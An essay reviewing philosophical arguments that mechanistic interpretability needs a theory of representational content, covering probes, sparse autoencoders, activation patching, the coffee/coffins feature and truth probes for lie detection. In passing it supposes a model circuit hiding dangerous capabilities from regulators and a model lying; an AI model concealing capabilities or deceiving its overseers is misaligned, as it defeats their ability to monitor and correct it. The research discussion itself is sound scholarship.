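# The philosophers' case that mechanistic interpretability needs a theory of representational content

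## What does it mean to say that a feature represents something?

Mechanistic interpretability is research that explains a neural network's behaviour by finding the internal parts and processes that cause it. Many of its findings are claims that some pattern inside a language model represents something, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, the plural number of a sentence's subject, or the truth of a statement. Philosophers have long argued over what makes such claims true of animals and people. Several of them, including Raphaël Millière, Cameron Buckner, Iwan Williams and Jacqueline Harding, now hold that interpretability needs an answer to the same question.

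### Activations, probes and interventions

A neural network passes its input through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the result on. Training adjusts the weights until the network performs its task well. A language model's basic task is to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, which successive layers revise based on the surrounding tokens.

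A network's activations are the numbers it produces internally for a given input. A list *h* of *d* activations can be treated as a point in *d*-dimensional space, which lets researchers describe activations geometrically. Each neuron corresponds to one axis of this space, and a direction is a fixed weighted mixture of many neurons. The projection *φ*ᵀ*h* measures how strongly *h* points along a direction *φ*. It is calculated by multiplying each neuron's value by its weight in the mixture and adding up the results.

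Directions became important because single neurons proved hard to interpret. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a human. A common explanation is superposition, in which the network encodes many more properties than it has dimensions by giving each property a direction almost at right angles to the others. This causes some interference between the properties. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, still classes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, partly because polysemantic neurons can appear even in a network with enough neurons for every property.

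A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to pull such mixtures apart. Its encoder turns an activation *h* into a much longer list *z*, and its decoder rebuilds *h* from *z* as a weighted sum of directions. The training objective, in its standard form, is to minimise

‖*h* − D(*z*)‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

where the first term penalises bad reconstruction and the second pushes most entries of *z* to zero. The result is a large dictionary of directions, only a few of which are active on any one input. The directions come without names. To name one, a researcher or an automated pipeline gathers the inputs on which it is most active and infers what they have in common. A label such as "Golden Gate Bridge" enters only at this last step, and nothing in the objective mentions bridges.

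A researcher using a probe chooses a property in advance. To look for grammatical number, for example, the researcher collects sentences with singular and plural subjects, records the network's activations at some layer, and trains a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart. High accuracy on new sentences shows that the activations contain information about number, but not that the network uses it. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. A good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word.

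Researchers test whether a network relies on some part of its activations by intervening, that is, by changing those activations and observing the effect on the output. The simplest intervention is ablation, in which they switch off one or more neurons and see what the network does worse. Ablation is imprecise because one neuron may contribute to many properties, and switching it off disturbs all of them.

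Activation patching is more selective. In Millière and Buckner's example, the researcher first runs the model on "The capital of France is", gets "Paris", and stores the activations. The researcher then runs it on "The capital of Germany is" and gets "Berlin". In a third run, the researcher enters the Germany prompt again but replaces one component's activations with those stored from the France run. If the model now answers "Paris", or gives "Paris" a much higher probability than before, that component carries information that affects the answer. Repeating this for each component shows which parts of the network matter for the task.

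It is harder to tell *which* information the component carries. It might have supplied the country France or the city Paris, or just made the word "Paris" more likely. Any of the three could produce the same switch in this experiment.

### Two senses of "feature"

Researchers call the things they find with these methods features, but they use the word both for parts of the network and for things in the images the network processes. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* (Williams 2024), a blog post for interpretability researchers, illustrates this with passages from two influential papers. Chris Olah and colleagues (2020) mostly use the word for parts of the network, which "are connected by weights", but they also describe neurons that recognise "dog related features, including heads", and those features are in the image. Nelson Elhage and colleagues (2022) mostly use it for things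 in the image, such as the colour red or a dog's snout, though they also count curve detectors, which are parts of the network, as a feature.

Later definitions of a feature still differ. Millière and Buckner defined features as human-interpretable properties of the input that the model represents internally, which puts them outside the network. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, define a feature as a subspace of the network's internal space and leave it to experiment whether a given subspace means anything, so their definition allows meaningless features. Barez and colleagues also define a feature as a geometric structure inside the network, but they rule out meaningless features by requiring that its activity both predict a concept and causally influence behaviour connected with that concept.

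Even researchers who agree that features are internal disagree about which internal things they are. Joshi and colleagues list four candidates in current use:

- a single neuron
- a linear direction in activation space
- an element of the dictionary that a sparse autoencoder learns
- a component of a circuit, meaning a part of the subnetwork that produces some behaviour

They attribute the variety to real disagreement about the right level of analysis. The use of "feature" to mean a property of the input is in addition to all four.

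Williams proposes borrowing the distinction between vehicle and content, which is standard in the philosophy of cognitive science. The *vehicle* of a representation is the internal thing that does the representing. Its *content* is what the vehicle represents, which may be an object, a property, a relation or, on some accounts, a whole fact. On a map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content. For the "Golden Gate Bridge feature", the vehicle is a direction in activation space and the content, if the label is right, is the bridge.

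The distinction separates research on what a model represents, for instance whether a vision model represents dogs or merely fluffy-looking things, from research on how it does so, by single neurons or by directions, and in which layer. A reader of the post replied that the loose usage may be too entrenched to change, and that a subtler confusion is between features that researchers find from their local statistics and features that they find from their effect on the whole computation. That seems right, but it is mostly a point about how to pick out vehicles, and it doesn't help determine their content.

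### Whether a state represents, and what

Both of these lines of research assume that the network represents something. Machine-learning researchers often use "representation" for any pattern of activation between input and output, and in that sense every network is full of representations. Philosophers use the word more narrowly. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes a representation as an internal component whose function is to encode information about something outside the system and thereby drive appropriate behaviour. The ripples on the pond carry information about the letters, but they have no such function. A probe can therefore decode information perfectly from a state that represents nothing.

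A researcher can also have good evidence that a state represents something without knowing what it represents. For example, they might have excellent evidence that a language model uses some state to keep track of the subject of a sentence, but not know whether the state represents plural number or just a noun ending in "s".

A *theory of content* is meant to answer the second question by explaining what makes a vehicle have one content and not another. Williams and colleagues ask, for example, why a given representation represents cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things. Suppose an image classifier has a direction on which every photograph of a cat scores high and every photograph of a dog scores low. Those scores are strong evidence against "dog" as the content. But if every cat-shaped thing in the photographs happened to be a cat, the scores fit "cat" and "cat-shaped thing" equally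 well, and no number of further photographs of the same sort would decide between them.

Other kinds of data help only up to a point. Suppose the classifier is shown a porcelain cat and the direction scores high again. Either the network correctly represents a cat-shaped thing, or it misrepresents an ornament as a cat. The score is the same in both cases, so choosing between them requires knowing which facts determine the content. These could be the vehicle's relation to inputs, its effect on outputs, the training examples that shaped it, its relations to other vehicles, or some combination. The main rival theories (causal, teleosemantic and structural) disagree about which facts matter.

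### Flies, bees and the possibility of error

The porcelain cat also shows why philosophers give so much weight to error. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, illustrate this with a frog. Flies cause a certain state in the frog's nervous system, and occasionally a bee does too. It is natural to say that the state represents a fly, and that the frog is mistaken when a bee triggers it.

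On the simplest causal theory, a state represents whatever causes it. If both flies and bees cause a state, its content is "fly or bee" rather than "fly", so the state is correct when a bee causes it. The same reasoning applies to every other apparent mistake, because whatever triggers the state becomes part of its content, and so the state can never be wrong.

Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, after the unwanted "or" in the content. It has been hard to solve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* recounts that Jerry Fodor published one attempted solution in 1987 and refined it in 1990. Other causal theories have followed. Counting only the usual causes does not obviously help either, because harmless shadows might trigger an animal's alarm state far more often than predators do, and the state might still be about predators.

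Millière and Buckner object to reading the frog's state as "fly or bee" because they think a representation must be capable of error. This capacity distinguishes it from a mere causal effect or a reflex such as a knee jerk, which can't be mistaken about anything.

A more practical reason is to explain failures. Given "The keys to the cabinet", a language model should continue with "are". If it continues with "is", an internal state may have represented the subject as singular, and the rest of the network may have processed that wrong information correctly. Or the state may have been right, and the error occurred later in the network. The first explanation is available only if the state can be wrong.

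*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, an online dialogue, considers a network with an activation vector that responds to horses and sometimes to a cow seen at night. A researcher who relies on correlations may well call the vector polysemantic. But perhaps it represents only horses, and the network sometimes mistakes a cow for a horse. Both descriptions fit the same record of which inputs activate the vector, and they call for different responses. The researcher should look for a cleaner decomposition of the activations if the vector is polysemantic, but there is nothing to decompose if it represents only horses.

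Not every unusual trigger causes an error, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?", which can make a person think of dogs without making them believe anything false. Language models presumably offer many similar cases. A prompt that asks for a famous red bridge in San Francisco might activate the Golden Gate Bridge direction without naming the bridge, and that would not be a mistake. So a theory of content has to explain which unusual causes produce mistakes and which produce harmless associations, and a list of the causes is not enough to do that.

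A related difficulty is how far back along the causal chain the content lies. A fly affects the frog through a pattern of light on the frog's retina, so the frog's state has at least two regular causes, and the question is why the state should represent the fly rather than the pattern. Philosophers call this the distality problem, and Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, hold that any theory of mental content must address both this and the disjunction problem. For a language model, the near cause is text. A direction that responds to discussions of the Golden Gate Bridge might represent the bridge or a family of phrases that people use when they write about it.

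One commenter on the dialogue proposed explaining error by predictions, without an elaborate theory. On this proposal, the horse vector is mistaken about the cow if and only if its activity leads to bad predictions, for example about what a flashlight would reveal. If the observer expects brown fur or black-and-white patches with equal confidence, then "horse or cow at night" may be the right description of the content. The proposal is attractive because its standard can be checked, and it works well for an animal that will go on to meet the cow. It is less clear how well it works for a language model, whose basic predictions are about text. A model that continues a flat-earther's essay with "the earth is flat" may have predicted the next words very well, as Steve points out in the dialogue, in which case it has made no mistake by the commenter's standard.

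## Why do these philosophers say that current evidence is not enough?

### A coffee feature that is active on coffins

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, describe a sparse-autoencoder feature labeled "references to coffee" that is also active on the word "coffins". They found it while testing claims by the AI company Anthropic that sparse autoencoders produce features people can interpret and that researchers can use these features to steer a model. They could not access the internals of Anthropic's models, so they used Llama 3.1, an openly available language model with 8 billion parameters, and existing autoencoders with about 32,000 features for each of its 32 layers. A "feature" in their study is an entry in an autoencoder's dictionary, and so a vehicle.

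Ronge and colleagues checked the labels, which another language model had written. They wrote short passages and recorded where each feature was active. They also strengthened or suppressed a feature while the model was writing and compared the result with the model's normal output.

Some features behaved as their labels suggested. One feature in layer 18, labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms", was active on "coffee", "espresso", and coffee words in German and Japanese. The model normally completed "My favorite drink is" with "a margarita", but completed it with "coffee" when the researchers strengthened this feature.

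The "references to coffee" feature in layer 29, however, was active on the token "coff", whether the word was "coffee" or "coffins". Ronge and colleagues gave the model the opening "He told me that, at the funeral, five people lowered the", which it normally continued with "coffin". When they strongly suppressed the feature, the model wrote "casket" instead. Similarly, a "Morocco" feature was active on "morsel" and "morals", and strengthening it made the model write "morning" more often.

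These examples are hand-picked, but Ronge and colleagues argue that even a few easily found failures matter if people want to rely on the method for safety. That seems a fair warning against trusting labels, though the study does not report how often they fail.

The coffee feature could represent coffee and misrepresent coffins, or it could correctly represent a string of letters. Ronge and colleagues conclude that it represents the token. They suggest three possible causes of such failures: the feature may combine several human concepts, the label may be wrong, or the steering may have failed. They do not consider that the feature might represent coffee and misrepresent coffins. Under their working definition, which they take from Freiesleben, part of a model represents a concept if it is active when the concept appears in the input and if changing it changes the concept's role in the output.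 This definition doesn't specify when a part that represents something is wrong, so it provides no obvious way to classify the coffin case as an error.

Their conclusion still looks right, to the extent that the evidence favours either reading. If the feature represented coffee and was misfiring, we would expect it to make text about a funeral worse, perhaps by pulling it towards cafés. Instead, it seems to have helped the model write "coffin", which fit the context.

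But this reasoning assumes that a vehicle's content is whatever makes sense of its contribution when the model does well. If content instead depends on a vehicle's most common cause, the feature might represent coffee, occasionally incorrectly, since "coff" presumably begins "coffee" far more often than "coffin" in ordinary text. A third option is the label that the automated labeller gave a feature in layer 1, "words and phrases related to coffee and coffins". More recordings of the feature's activity would not settle which way of assigning content is correct.

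### The argument and where to resist it

The argument for a theory of content generalises from cases like this. It is clearest in Millière and Buckner's 2026 survey, and can be set out in five steps:

1. A successful probe shows that a vehicle carries information about some property.
2. A successful intervention shows that the network's output depends on the vehicle.
3. A vehicle represents something only if there is a standard by which it can be correct or incorrect.
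4. Probes and interventions do not supply this standard, even in combination.
5. So something else must supply it, which is the job of a theory of content.

The ripples in Millière and Buckner's pond carry information that nothing uses, so the example illustrates only why probes are not enough. Showing that something uses the information might not be enough either. Suppose a float in the pond rings a bell whenever a certain pattern of ripples reaches it, and one day a duck makes that pattern. If the owner installed the float to announce letters, this is a false alarm. If the float drifted into place by accident, the bell simply rings when ripples of that shape arrive, and it is hard to see what it could be wrong about, even though the ripples and the mechanism are the same in both cases.

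A critic can dispute each step of the argument. The claim about probes may be too generous, because a probe can succeed by detecting something that merely accompanies the property of interest. Millière and Buckner cite the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann, who tested probes that other researchers had trained to recognise true statements. The probes did worse than chance on the negations of the same statements, so they had probably learned a superficial correlate of truth. This is a serious problem for particular findings, but it doesn't weaken the argument, which only requires that probes show no more than information.

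The claim that interventions show only that the output depends on the vehicle may understate the evidence. Suppose a researcher removes information about grammatical number from a model's activations, and its verbs stop agreeing with their subjects while everything else stays intact. The output has changed in just the way one would expect if the vehicle represented number. Millière and Buckner include this in their use condition, which requires behaviour to change in a way that makes sense given the proposed content. An optimist could say that representing something consists only in producing enough results like this.

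Machine-learning researchers who use the word "representation" loosely implicitly deny that representation requires a standard of correctness. Millière and Buckner also mention a much stricter view, on which only a state that a creature can use in conscious planning or imagination counts as a representation. They side with mainstream naturalistic theories, which fall in between. This is partly a choice about how to use a word, but the loose usage rules out explaining a model's failures by misrepresentation.

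The fourth step is the most contentious. An interpretability researcher might reply that English grammar already provides the standard of correctness, since it determines which verb is correct. Suppose a model continues "The key to the cabinets" with "are". A probe reads "plural" from some vehicle, and when the researcher changes the vehicle to "singular", the model writes "is". The original representation therefore appears to have been wrong.

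However, grammar only shows that the *verb* is wrong. If the vehicle represents the number of the nearest noun, "plural" was correct, and the model's mistake was using it to choose the verb. More sentences can provide evidence against this hypothesis, for instance if the vehicle usually matches the subject when the two nouns differ in number. But perhaps the vehicle represents the number of the verb that the model is about to write. In that case the vehicle may never be wrong, even when the model makes a grammatical mistake, and if it always matches the verb, no further sentence will refute the hypothesis. To reject it, the researcher has to explain why the vehicle should be judged by the subject and not by the verb. One possible explanation is that training rewarded the model for correct agreement, and the vehicle helped by tracking subjects. That is a fact about the vehicle's history, which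 neither the probe nor the intervention establishes.

Finally, a critic might accept that something else must supply the standard but deny that it has to be a *theory*. Millière and Buckner themselves allow that the designers' intentions could determine what a state is for in some artificial systems. A researcher might also stipulate a standard that suits their purpose. The final step therefore depends on whether these alternatives are good enough, and on what the rival theories would add.

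### The strong claim and the weak one

Not all of these philosophers endorse this argument. In their 2024 survey, Millière and Buckner offered the pond analogy and, in one passage, three criteria from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. The criteria are that a vehicle must carry the relevant information, the system must use that information, and the vehicle must be able to misrepresent.

Millière and Buckner go much further in their 2026 survey. They hold that nobody can tell a genuine representation from a mere causal mediator without a theory that specifies what a state has the function of being about. A mere causal mediator passes on an influence but can't be wrong about anything. They also demote Harding's third criterion to a diagnostic that researchers can apply once a theory has supplied the standard. Here they follow David Chalmers, who holds that any theory of content must allow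 for error, but that the possibility of error doesn't itself determine content.

These philosophers still accept that probes and interventions provide converging evidence that language models represent syntax. Next-token prediction plausibly selects for states that track the grammatical roles of words, which gives them an account of function to combine with the experiments. They claim that the experiments alone would not be enough.

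The strong claim is about whether a state represents anything, while a theory of content mainly explains what it represents. It is possible to know that a state represents something without knowing what. A driver in an unfamiliar car can be sure that a dial indicates something, because somebody put it on the dashboard, without knowing whether it measures oil pressure or temperature. Likewise, a researcher might have good reason to think that training selected an internal state for keeping track of something, and conclude that the state can be wrong, before finding out what it tracks. So the strong claim seems to require an account of function, but not necessarily a complete theory of content.

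In a position paper first posted in June 2025, Williams and colleagues present theories of content as a resource for researchers who want to find the components that explain behaviour rather than mere correlations. Their main example is Harding's work, which turns philosophical criteria into advice on choosing probes and interventions. They also think philosophy can suggest new questions, such as whether a model that represents Paris and France separately can combine these representations to represent the fact that Paris is the capital of France. They claim less than Millière and Buckner, who argue that claims about representation are unsupported until a theory of content is in place.

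Williams and colleagues argue that interpretability needs philosophy for more than questions about content. Another question is how to divide a network into components. They suggest judging each decomposition by how well it serves a particular purpose, and they reject the idea that only one is correct. They also want researchers who study deception to distinguish between a circuit that hides dangerous capabilities from regulators and one that withholds a public figure's home address.

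The paper's later version keeps this overall position but answers six objections, up from four in the 2025 version, and adds a case study on introspection. Its acknowledgements thank three referees and an area chair at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. This shows that the conference reviewed the paper, but not that it accepted it.

### Has philosophy improved any experiments?

Two of the objections in the original version are that philosophers theorise from the armchair and that they know too little about machine learning. Williams and colleagues concede that both are sometimes true, but point to philosophers who replicate experiments or have technical training. Another objection is that interpretability researchers already draw on philosophy. Williams and colleagues reply that these researchers often do so selectively.

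A harder objection is that interpretability researchers can do the philosophy themselves. Williams and colleagues agree that scientists can contribute, but they think doing it well takes philosophical training and knowledge of the literature. Philosophers are also freer to question the framing of a problem, because they don't have to build the systems.

This is a decent argument for collaboration, because somebody on the team should know the literature, though a motivated researcher could learn it. It gives only weak support to the idea that this person would conclude that interpretability needs a theory of content. Ronge and Maier work in a philosophy department and Eberhardt in a humanities division, yet they end their coffee study by recommending *less* attention to what features represent.

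The revised version adds a blunter objection under the heading "Prove it!". An example of philosophy improving an experiment would answer it, and Williams and colleagues describe two candidates.

In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained probes to tell true statements from false ones in a language model, and described this as extracting the model's internal belief. Levinstein and Herrmann objected that the probes did not generalise, and that a state is not a belief unless the system uses it to guide behaviour. Marks and Tegmark then built better datasets. They also changed activations along the directions their probes found, which led models to treat false statements as true and true ones as false. Williams and colleagues report that Marks and Tegmark were responding partly to the philosophers' concerns.

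Adding a causal test to a correlational one was a real improvement. But poor generalisation is an ordinary methodological complaint, as Williams and colleagues more or less acknowledge. The philosophical part of the criticism was the demand that the model *use* the information. None of this required a theory of why a state is about truth rather than, say, what most people believe.

The other candidate is introspection. The philosopher Robert Long wrote about introspection in language models in 2023 and later worked with Binder and colleagues on an experiment. They trained one model to predict its own behaviour and a second model to predict the first model's behaviour. The first model did better, which suggests that it had some access to itself that the second lacked. Jack Lindsey at Anthropic then inserted the activation pattern for a chosen concept into a model and asked whether it noticed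 an unusual thought. In 2026 the philosopher Harvey Lederman and the linguist Kyle Mahowald reported that this kind of introspection is "content-agnostic". The models they studied could detect that something had happened to their activations but could not reliably identify the concept.

Philosophy plausibly helped here too. A true statement about oneself is not introspective if an outsider could have made it on the same evidence, and Binder and colleagues included a second model to rule out that possibility. But this point concerns introspection and does not determine what any internal state represents.

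If anything, the researchers in the later experiments take content for granted. To score a model's answer, they have to know which concept they inserted, and they go by the word they used to produce the activation pattern. Suppose a pattern made with the word "coffee" encoded the letters "coff", and the model reported a thought about coffins. The researchers would mark the answer wrong, though the model might have been reporting its state fairly well. So a theory of content could matter for such experiments, but the researchers did not use one. Both cases support the modest claim that philosophical distinctions can improve interpretability research, but they give little support to the stronger claim about causal mediators.

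### Starting from behaviour

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, agree that current evidence is not enough, but they ask for more evidence about behaviour, not for a theory of content. They criticize a method for attributing beliefs, desires and intentions to language models. In this method, researchers find an internal state, compare it with a list of things that beliefs typically do, and call it a belief if it matches.

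Friedman and Duede object that other states may match the list equally well. A lawyer can accept that a client is innocent for the purposes of the trial without believing it. Acceptance guides action and has to be fairly coherent, just like belief, so a probe for truth may not distinguish them. They differ in how they respond to changing circumstances, because acceptance varies with the practical stakes and belief should follow the evidence. Friedman and Duede also raise a version of the coffee problem. They worry that a supposed truth probe might detect what experts widely believe, since this overlaps so much with the truth in the training data.

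Friedman and Duede raise a similar concern about Iwan Williams's own work on intentions. In one experiment, a model writing a rhyming couplet settled on one rhyme word while a rejected alternative continued to influence the line. Williams took this as evidence against the model having the kind of commitment that intentions involve. Friedman and Duede reply that people also keep a plan B in mind, and it affects how they carry out plan A. They think looking at the internal states in isolation can't settle the matter.

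Friedman and Duede propose instead to study what models do while systematically varying the prompt, the available tools, the earlier conversation and the training. They favour severe tests, which a hypothesis would almost certainly fail if it were false. In one of their examples, Geng and colleagues asked models for their views on questions such as banning single-use plastics, and had them choose between disposable and reusable utensils. Both the stated views and the choices shifted after the models had debated the issue or read about it. Friedman and Duede point out that one can report this result, and take it into account when deploying a model, without deciding whether the model has beliefs.

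Ronge and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their experiments. They would rather ask what manipulating a feature does, and how reliably researchers can predict the effect, than what the feature represents. They compare this to approving a drug based on its effects on patients, without fully understanding how it works.

Williams and colleagues are closer to this view than the titles of the two position papers suggest. They consider the contrast between mechanistic and behavioural research misleading, because unexpected behaviour in edge cases can show which algorithm a model is using, and because an internal part, especially a representation, explains little until researchers know what it contributes to behaviour. The two papers do not cite each other, but both draw on a 2017 article by Krakauer and colleagues, who argued that neuroscientists cannot understand neural circuits without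 careful study of behaviour. The papers differ mainly in emphasis. Friedman and Duede keep a role for mechanistic tools but doubt that they provide even the largest part of the explanation.

Their proposal is most convincing for questions about trust and deployment, where people mostly want to predict behaviour. It less clearly answers the argument for a theory of content. Friedman and Duede are mainly concerned with whole states of mind such as belief, and a direction in activation space could represent grammatical number without being part of a belief. Observing more varied behaviour also helps only to decide between hypotheses that predict different behaviour. Testing the coffee feature on a passage about coffins showed that its label was incomplete. But everything the model did in that test is compatible both with the feature representing coffee and sometimes being wrong, and with it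 representing the letters *coff*. Choosing between these hypotheses still requires some view about what makes a state wrong.

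## How can a claim about representation be tested?

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding 2023) makes the most detailed proposal. It turns conditions for representation that many philosophers accept into experiments on language models. In one example, the language model BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that BERT represented "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, the researcher has to know what it would take for part of BERT to represent a word as a verb, and to do so wrongly.

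### Harding's three criteria

Harding divides a network at some layer. Everything before that point produces activations, and everything after it turns them into an output. The vehicle is the whole pattern of activations that the layer produces across the inputs of some task. It represents a property if it meets three criteria:

- **Information:** the pattern of activations carries information about the property.
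- **Use:** the system uses that information to perform the task.
- **Misrepresentation:** the activations for a particular input could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

Harding presents these as building blocks that different theories of content can develop, not as a theory of content or as strictly necessary and sufficient conditions. She also describes the matching experiments as ideals that real experiments approximate, so the evidence for a representation comes in degrees.

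### Reading the number of a subject

Millière and Buckner illustrate the method in their 2026 survey with the grammatical number of a sentence's subject. The researcher starts by training a probe to output "singular" or "plural" from the activations at some layer. On Harding's account, the information criterion holds if the probe succeeds on new sentences. The relevant quantity is the mutual information between the property *Z* and the activations *h*:

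I(*Z*; *h*) = H(*Z*) − H(*Z* | *h*)

H(*Z*) is the uncertainty about the subject's number before anyone looks at the activations, and H(*Z* | *h*) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's expected prediction loss can't be lower than H(*Z* | *h*), so the information the activations carry about the number is at least H(*Z*) minus that loss.

Measuring the information in a probe's output does little to settle what the model represents. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the output matches the subject's number (singular or plural) in 900 of 1,000 sentences, and the number of the noun nearest the verb in 850. If singular and plural are equally common and the errors are symmetric, the output carries about 0.53 bits about the subject's number and 0.39 bits about the nearest noun's, so it looks like a noisy subject detector.

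But suppose the two nouns differ in number in only 200 of the sentences. The readout matches exactly one noun in each of those, and both or neither in each of the other 800. Given the totals, it must match both in 775 sentences, only the subject in 125, and only the nearest noun in 75. So it matches the subject in 62.5% of the sentences where the two hypotheses make different predictions, compared with 90% overall. In those 200 sentences, the readout also carries the same amount of information about both nouns, because the number of one determines the number of the other.

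Harding therefore recommends experimenting on inputs where properties that are usually correlated vary independently. She also gives advice on choosing probes, because a powerful enough probe might compute the subject's number from activations that merely preserve the sentence. She treats probes as stand-ins for the ways later layers might read the activations, which is a reason to prefer linear probes and the smallest probes that succeed. Researchers can also exclude any type of probe that learns randomly assigned labels, since it is memorising them. She also recommends training several probes, because any single probe may not match how the network reads the information.

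### Removing the information

The use criterion calls for an intervention that makes every plausible probe less certain about the subject's number while leaving the outputs of probes for other properties almost unchanged. The model's performance should then get worse in a way that fits the hypothesis. In an example Harding credits to a referee, a model gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1% after "the man with the children". If the intervention changes this to 50% each, that is evidence that the model was using number, but a switch to 99% "was" and 1% "were" is not, even if the answer is worse.

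A common way to remove information about a property is *iterative nullspace projection*. The researcher trains a linear probe, deletes the part of each activation that lies along the directions the probe relies on, and trains another probe on what remains, repeating this until linear probes can no longer recover the property. Harding lists among the method's applications a 2022 study by Lasri and colleagues, which Millière and Buckner use as evidence that models use grammatical number for agreement.

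Harding has two objections to testing content by deleting a probe's direction. A non-linear probe can sometimes still recover the property afterwards, so the later layers might recover it too. More importantly, the deletion can also change other properties. Suppose the probes for the subject and the nearest noun use directions of length 1 whose overlap (their dot product) is 0.6, and positive scores mean "plural". An activation scores 2 on the subject direction and 1 on the noun direction. Deleting the subject direction reduces the subject score to 0, but also reduces the noun score by 0.6 × 2, from 1 to −0.2. The noun readout changes to "singular", although the researcher meant to leave it alone.

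If agreement then fails, the cause could be the lost information about the subject or the altered information about the noun. So the method can't distinguish a hypothesised content from a confounding one when their directions overlap, and overlap seems especially likely for properties that usually occur together. Harding still thinks the method provides coarse evidence about which parts of the activations matter.

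As an alternative, Harding suggests changing the activations in small steps and penalizing any change in the outputs of the other probes. The researcher can compare the side effects with those of random changes of the same size. Sometimes it may be impossible to alter one property without the other, and Harding accepts that it may then be indeterminate which of them the vehicle represents.

In activation patching, the researcher copies in activations from another sentence, so they don't need to find a direction. But Harding points out that this assumes the copied activations represent the other sentence correctly, which is part of what the researcher wants to find out.

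### Correcting a mistake

In the last step of Millière and Buckner's example, the model wrongly produces a plural verb for a sentence with a singular subject. The researcher checks whether the readout was "plural", then shifts the activations until it is "singular", keeping everything else as constant as possible. If the model now produces a singular verb, Millière and Buckner count this as defeasible evidence that the original state misrepresented the subject. Harding similarly defines activations as misrepresenting a property if moving them towards the true value improves the output in the expected way.

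But flipping the readout would flip the verb even if the vehicle instead represented "a plural verb comes next", and then the original state was correct. The experiment needs a "true value" to move the readout towards, and the researcher chose that value by deciding in advance that the property was the number of the subject.

Another use of the same readout could separate the two hypotheses. The model should continue "The keys to the cabinet fell, so Anna picked" with "them up", and the verb "fell" has the same form in the singular and the plural. If flipping the readout makes the model write "it up", the vehicle seems to carry the number of the keys and not just information about the coming verb. If the model still writes "them up", the verb hypothesis gains some support, although the model might keep a second record of number for pronouns. A sceptic could also propose that the content is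 "the next word that shows number will be plural", and the researcher would have to find a further use that tests this.

### Does the possibility of error belong on the list?

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, keeps most of Harding's approach but drops misrepresentation. Yetman holds that an internal state represents a feature, in the sense of a content, if four conditions are met:

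- **Information:** the state carries information about the feature, meaning that their mutual information is above zero.
- **Exploitability:** the system is able to exploit that information.
- **Behaviour:** exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, which means behaviour that survives small changes in circumstances.
- **Role:** the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour.

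These criteria are jointly sufficient, and Yetman takes no position on whether they are necessary. Unlike Harding's criteria, they are not tied to a single task. A map of Toronto should help explain many different journeys, and Yetman expects the same of an internal representation. The pronoun test above takes a similar approach.

Harding includes misrepresentation because researchers want to explain failures as well as successes. Yetman replies that accuracy and inaccuracy don't explain success or failure on their own. For example, a traveller who holds an accurate map the wrong way round will reliably get lost, while a driver whose map shows only the highways correctly will do fine by staying on them. Yetman adds that knowledge is a representational state that can't be false.

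The map examples show that performance is an unreliable guide to error. Harding can accept this, since she says that misrepresentation typically, but not always, makes performance worse. The examples don't show that something could represent without being able to be wrong. The highway map is wrong about the side streets even if nobody drives down them, and Yetman's example depends on this. The point about knowledge isn't decisive either, because the internal state of someone who knows that it is raining could presumably have occurred on a dry day, when it would have been a false belief.

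Yetman may still be right that error doesn't belong on a checklist for individual states. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) gives a better reason, which Millière and Buckner adopted in 2026. He argues that the possibility of error is a test for theories of content, not individual states. In most theories, information, use or both determine content. Probes correspond roughly to information, and interventions to use.

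The verb example supports the philosophers' decision to postpone the correction experiment until a theory defines what counts as correct, because the experiment could not establish which value was true.

In *Use and usability* (2026), a review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, Baker, Lange and colleagues describe two less demanding ways to get a standard. They agree that information is not enough. Someone wearing glasses that flip the visual image will reach in the wrong direction, even though their visual states carry as much information about the scene as anyone else's.

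One option is to define error by a task. People sometimes see faces in electrical outlets. If a brain area responded identically to outlets and faces, then judging only by the information it carries, it would represent "face or outlet". But if the task is to identify other people, the response to an outlet is a mistake. The other option is to define error by the format that later processing can use. A complicated boundary might separate the activity patterns for faces from those for outlets, while later processing can draw only a straight one. An outlet whose pattern falls on the face side of the straight boundary then counts as misrepresented.

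Researchers can use either standard, but the task standard depends heavily on how they describe the task. A "plural" readout for "The key to the cabinets" is an error if the language model's task is to choose a verb that agrees with the subject, but it may not be if the task is to predict what people write, since people sometimes write "are" there. The format standard explains how a mistake could arise, but it assumes that the boundary *should* separate faces from outlets rather than face-like things from everything else.

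### Probes for truth

These problems matter most in practice for truth, because a probe that reliably detected it could help catch a model lying. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested Azaria and Mitchell's probes and a second method, by Burns and colleagues. According to Yetman's summary, they used the 30-billion-parameter version of LLaMA and six sets of true and false statements. The probes did well on the original statements but failed on their negations. Adding some negated statements to the training data did not fix this for other negated sets.

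Millière and Buckner suggest that such a probe might have learned something like "is a simple, positive sentence found on Wikipedia". Yetman is less worried, because a vehicle that tracks a correlate of truth still carries some information about truth. That is correct, but it doesn't much help anyone who wants a lie detector, since the correlation is likely to fail for lies.

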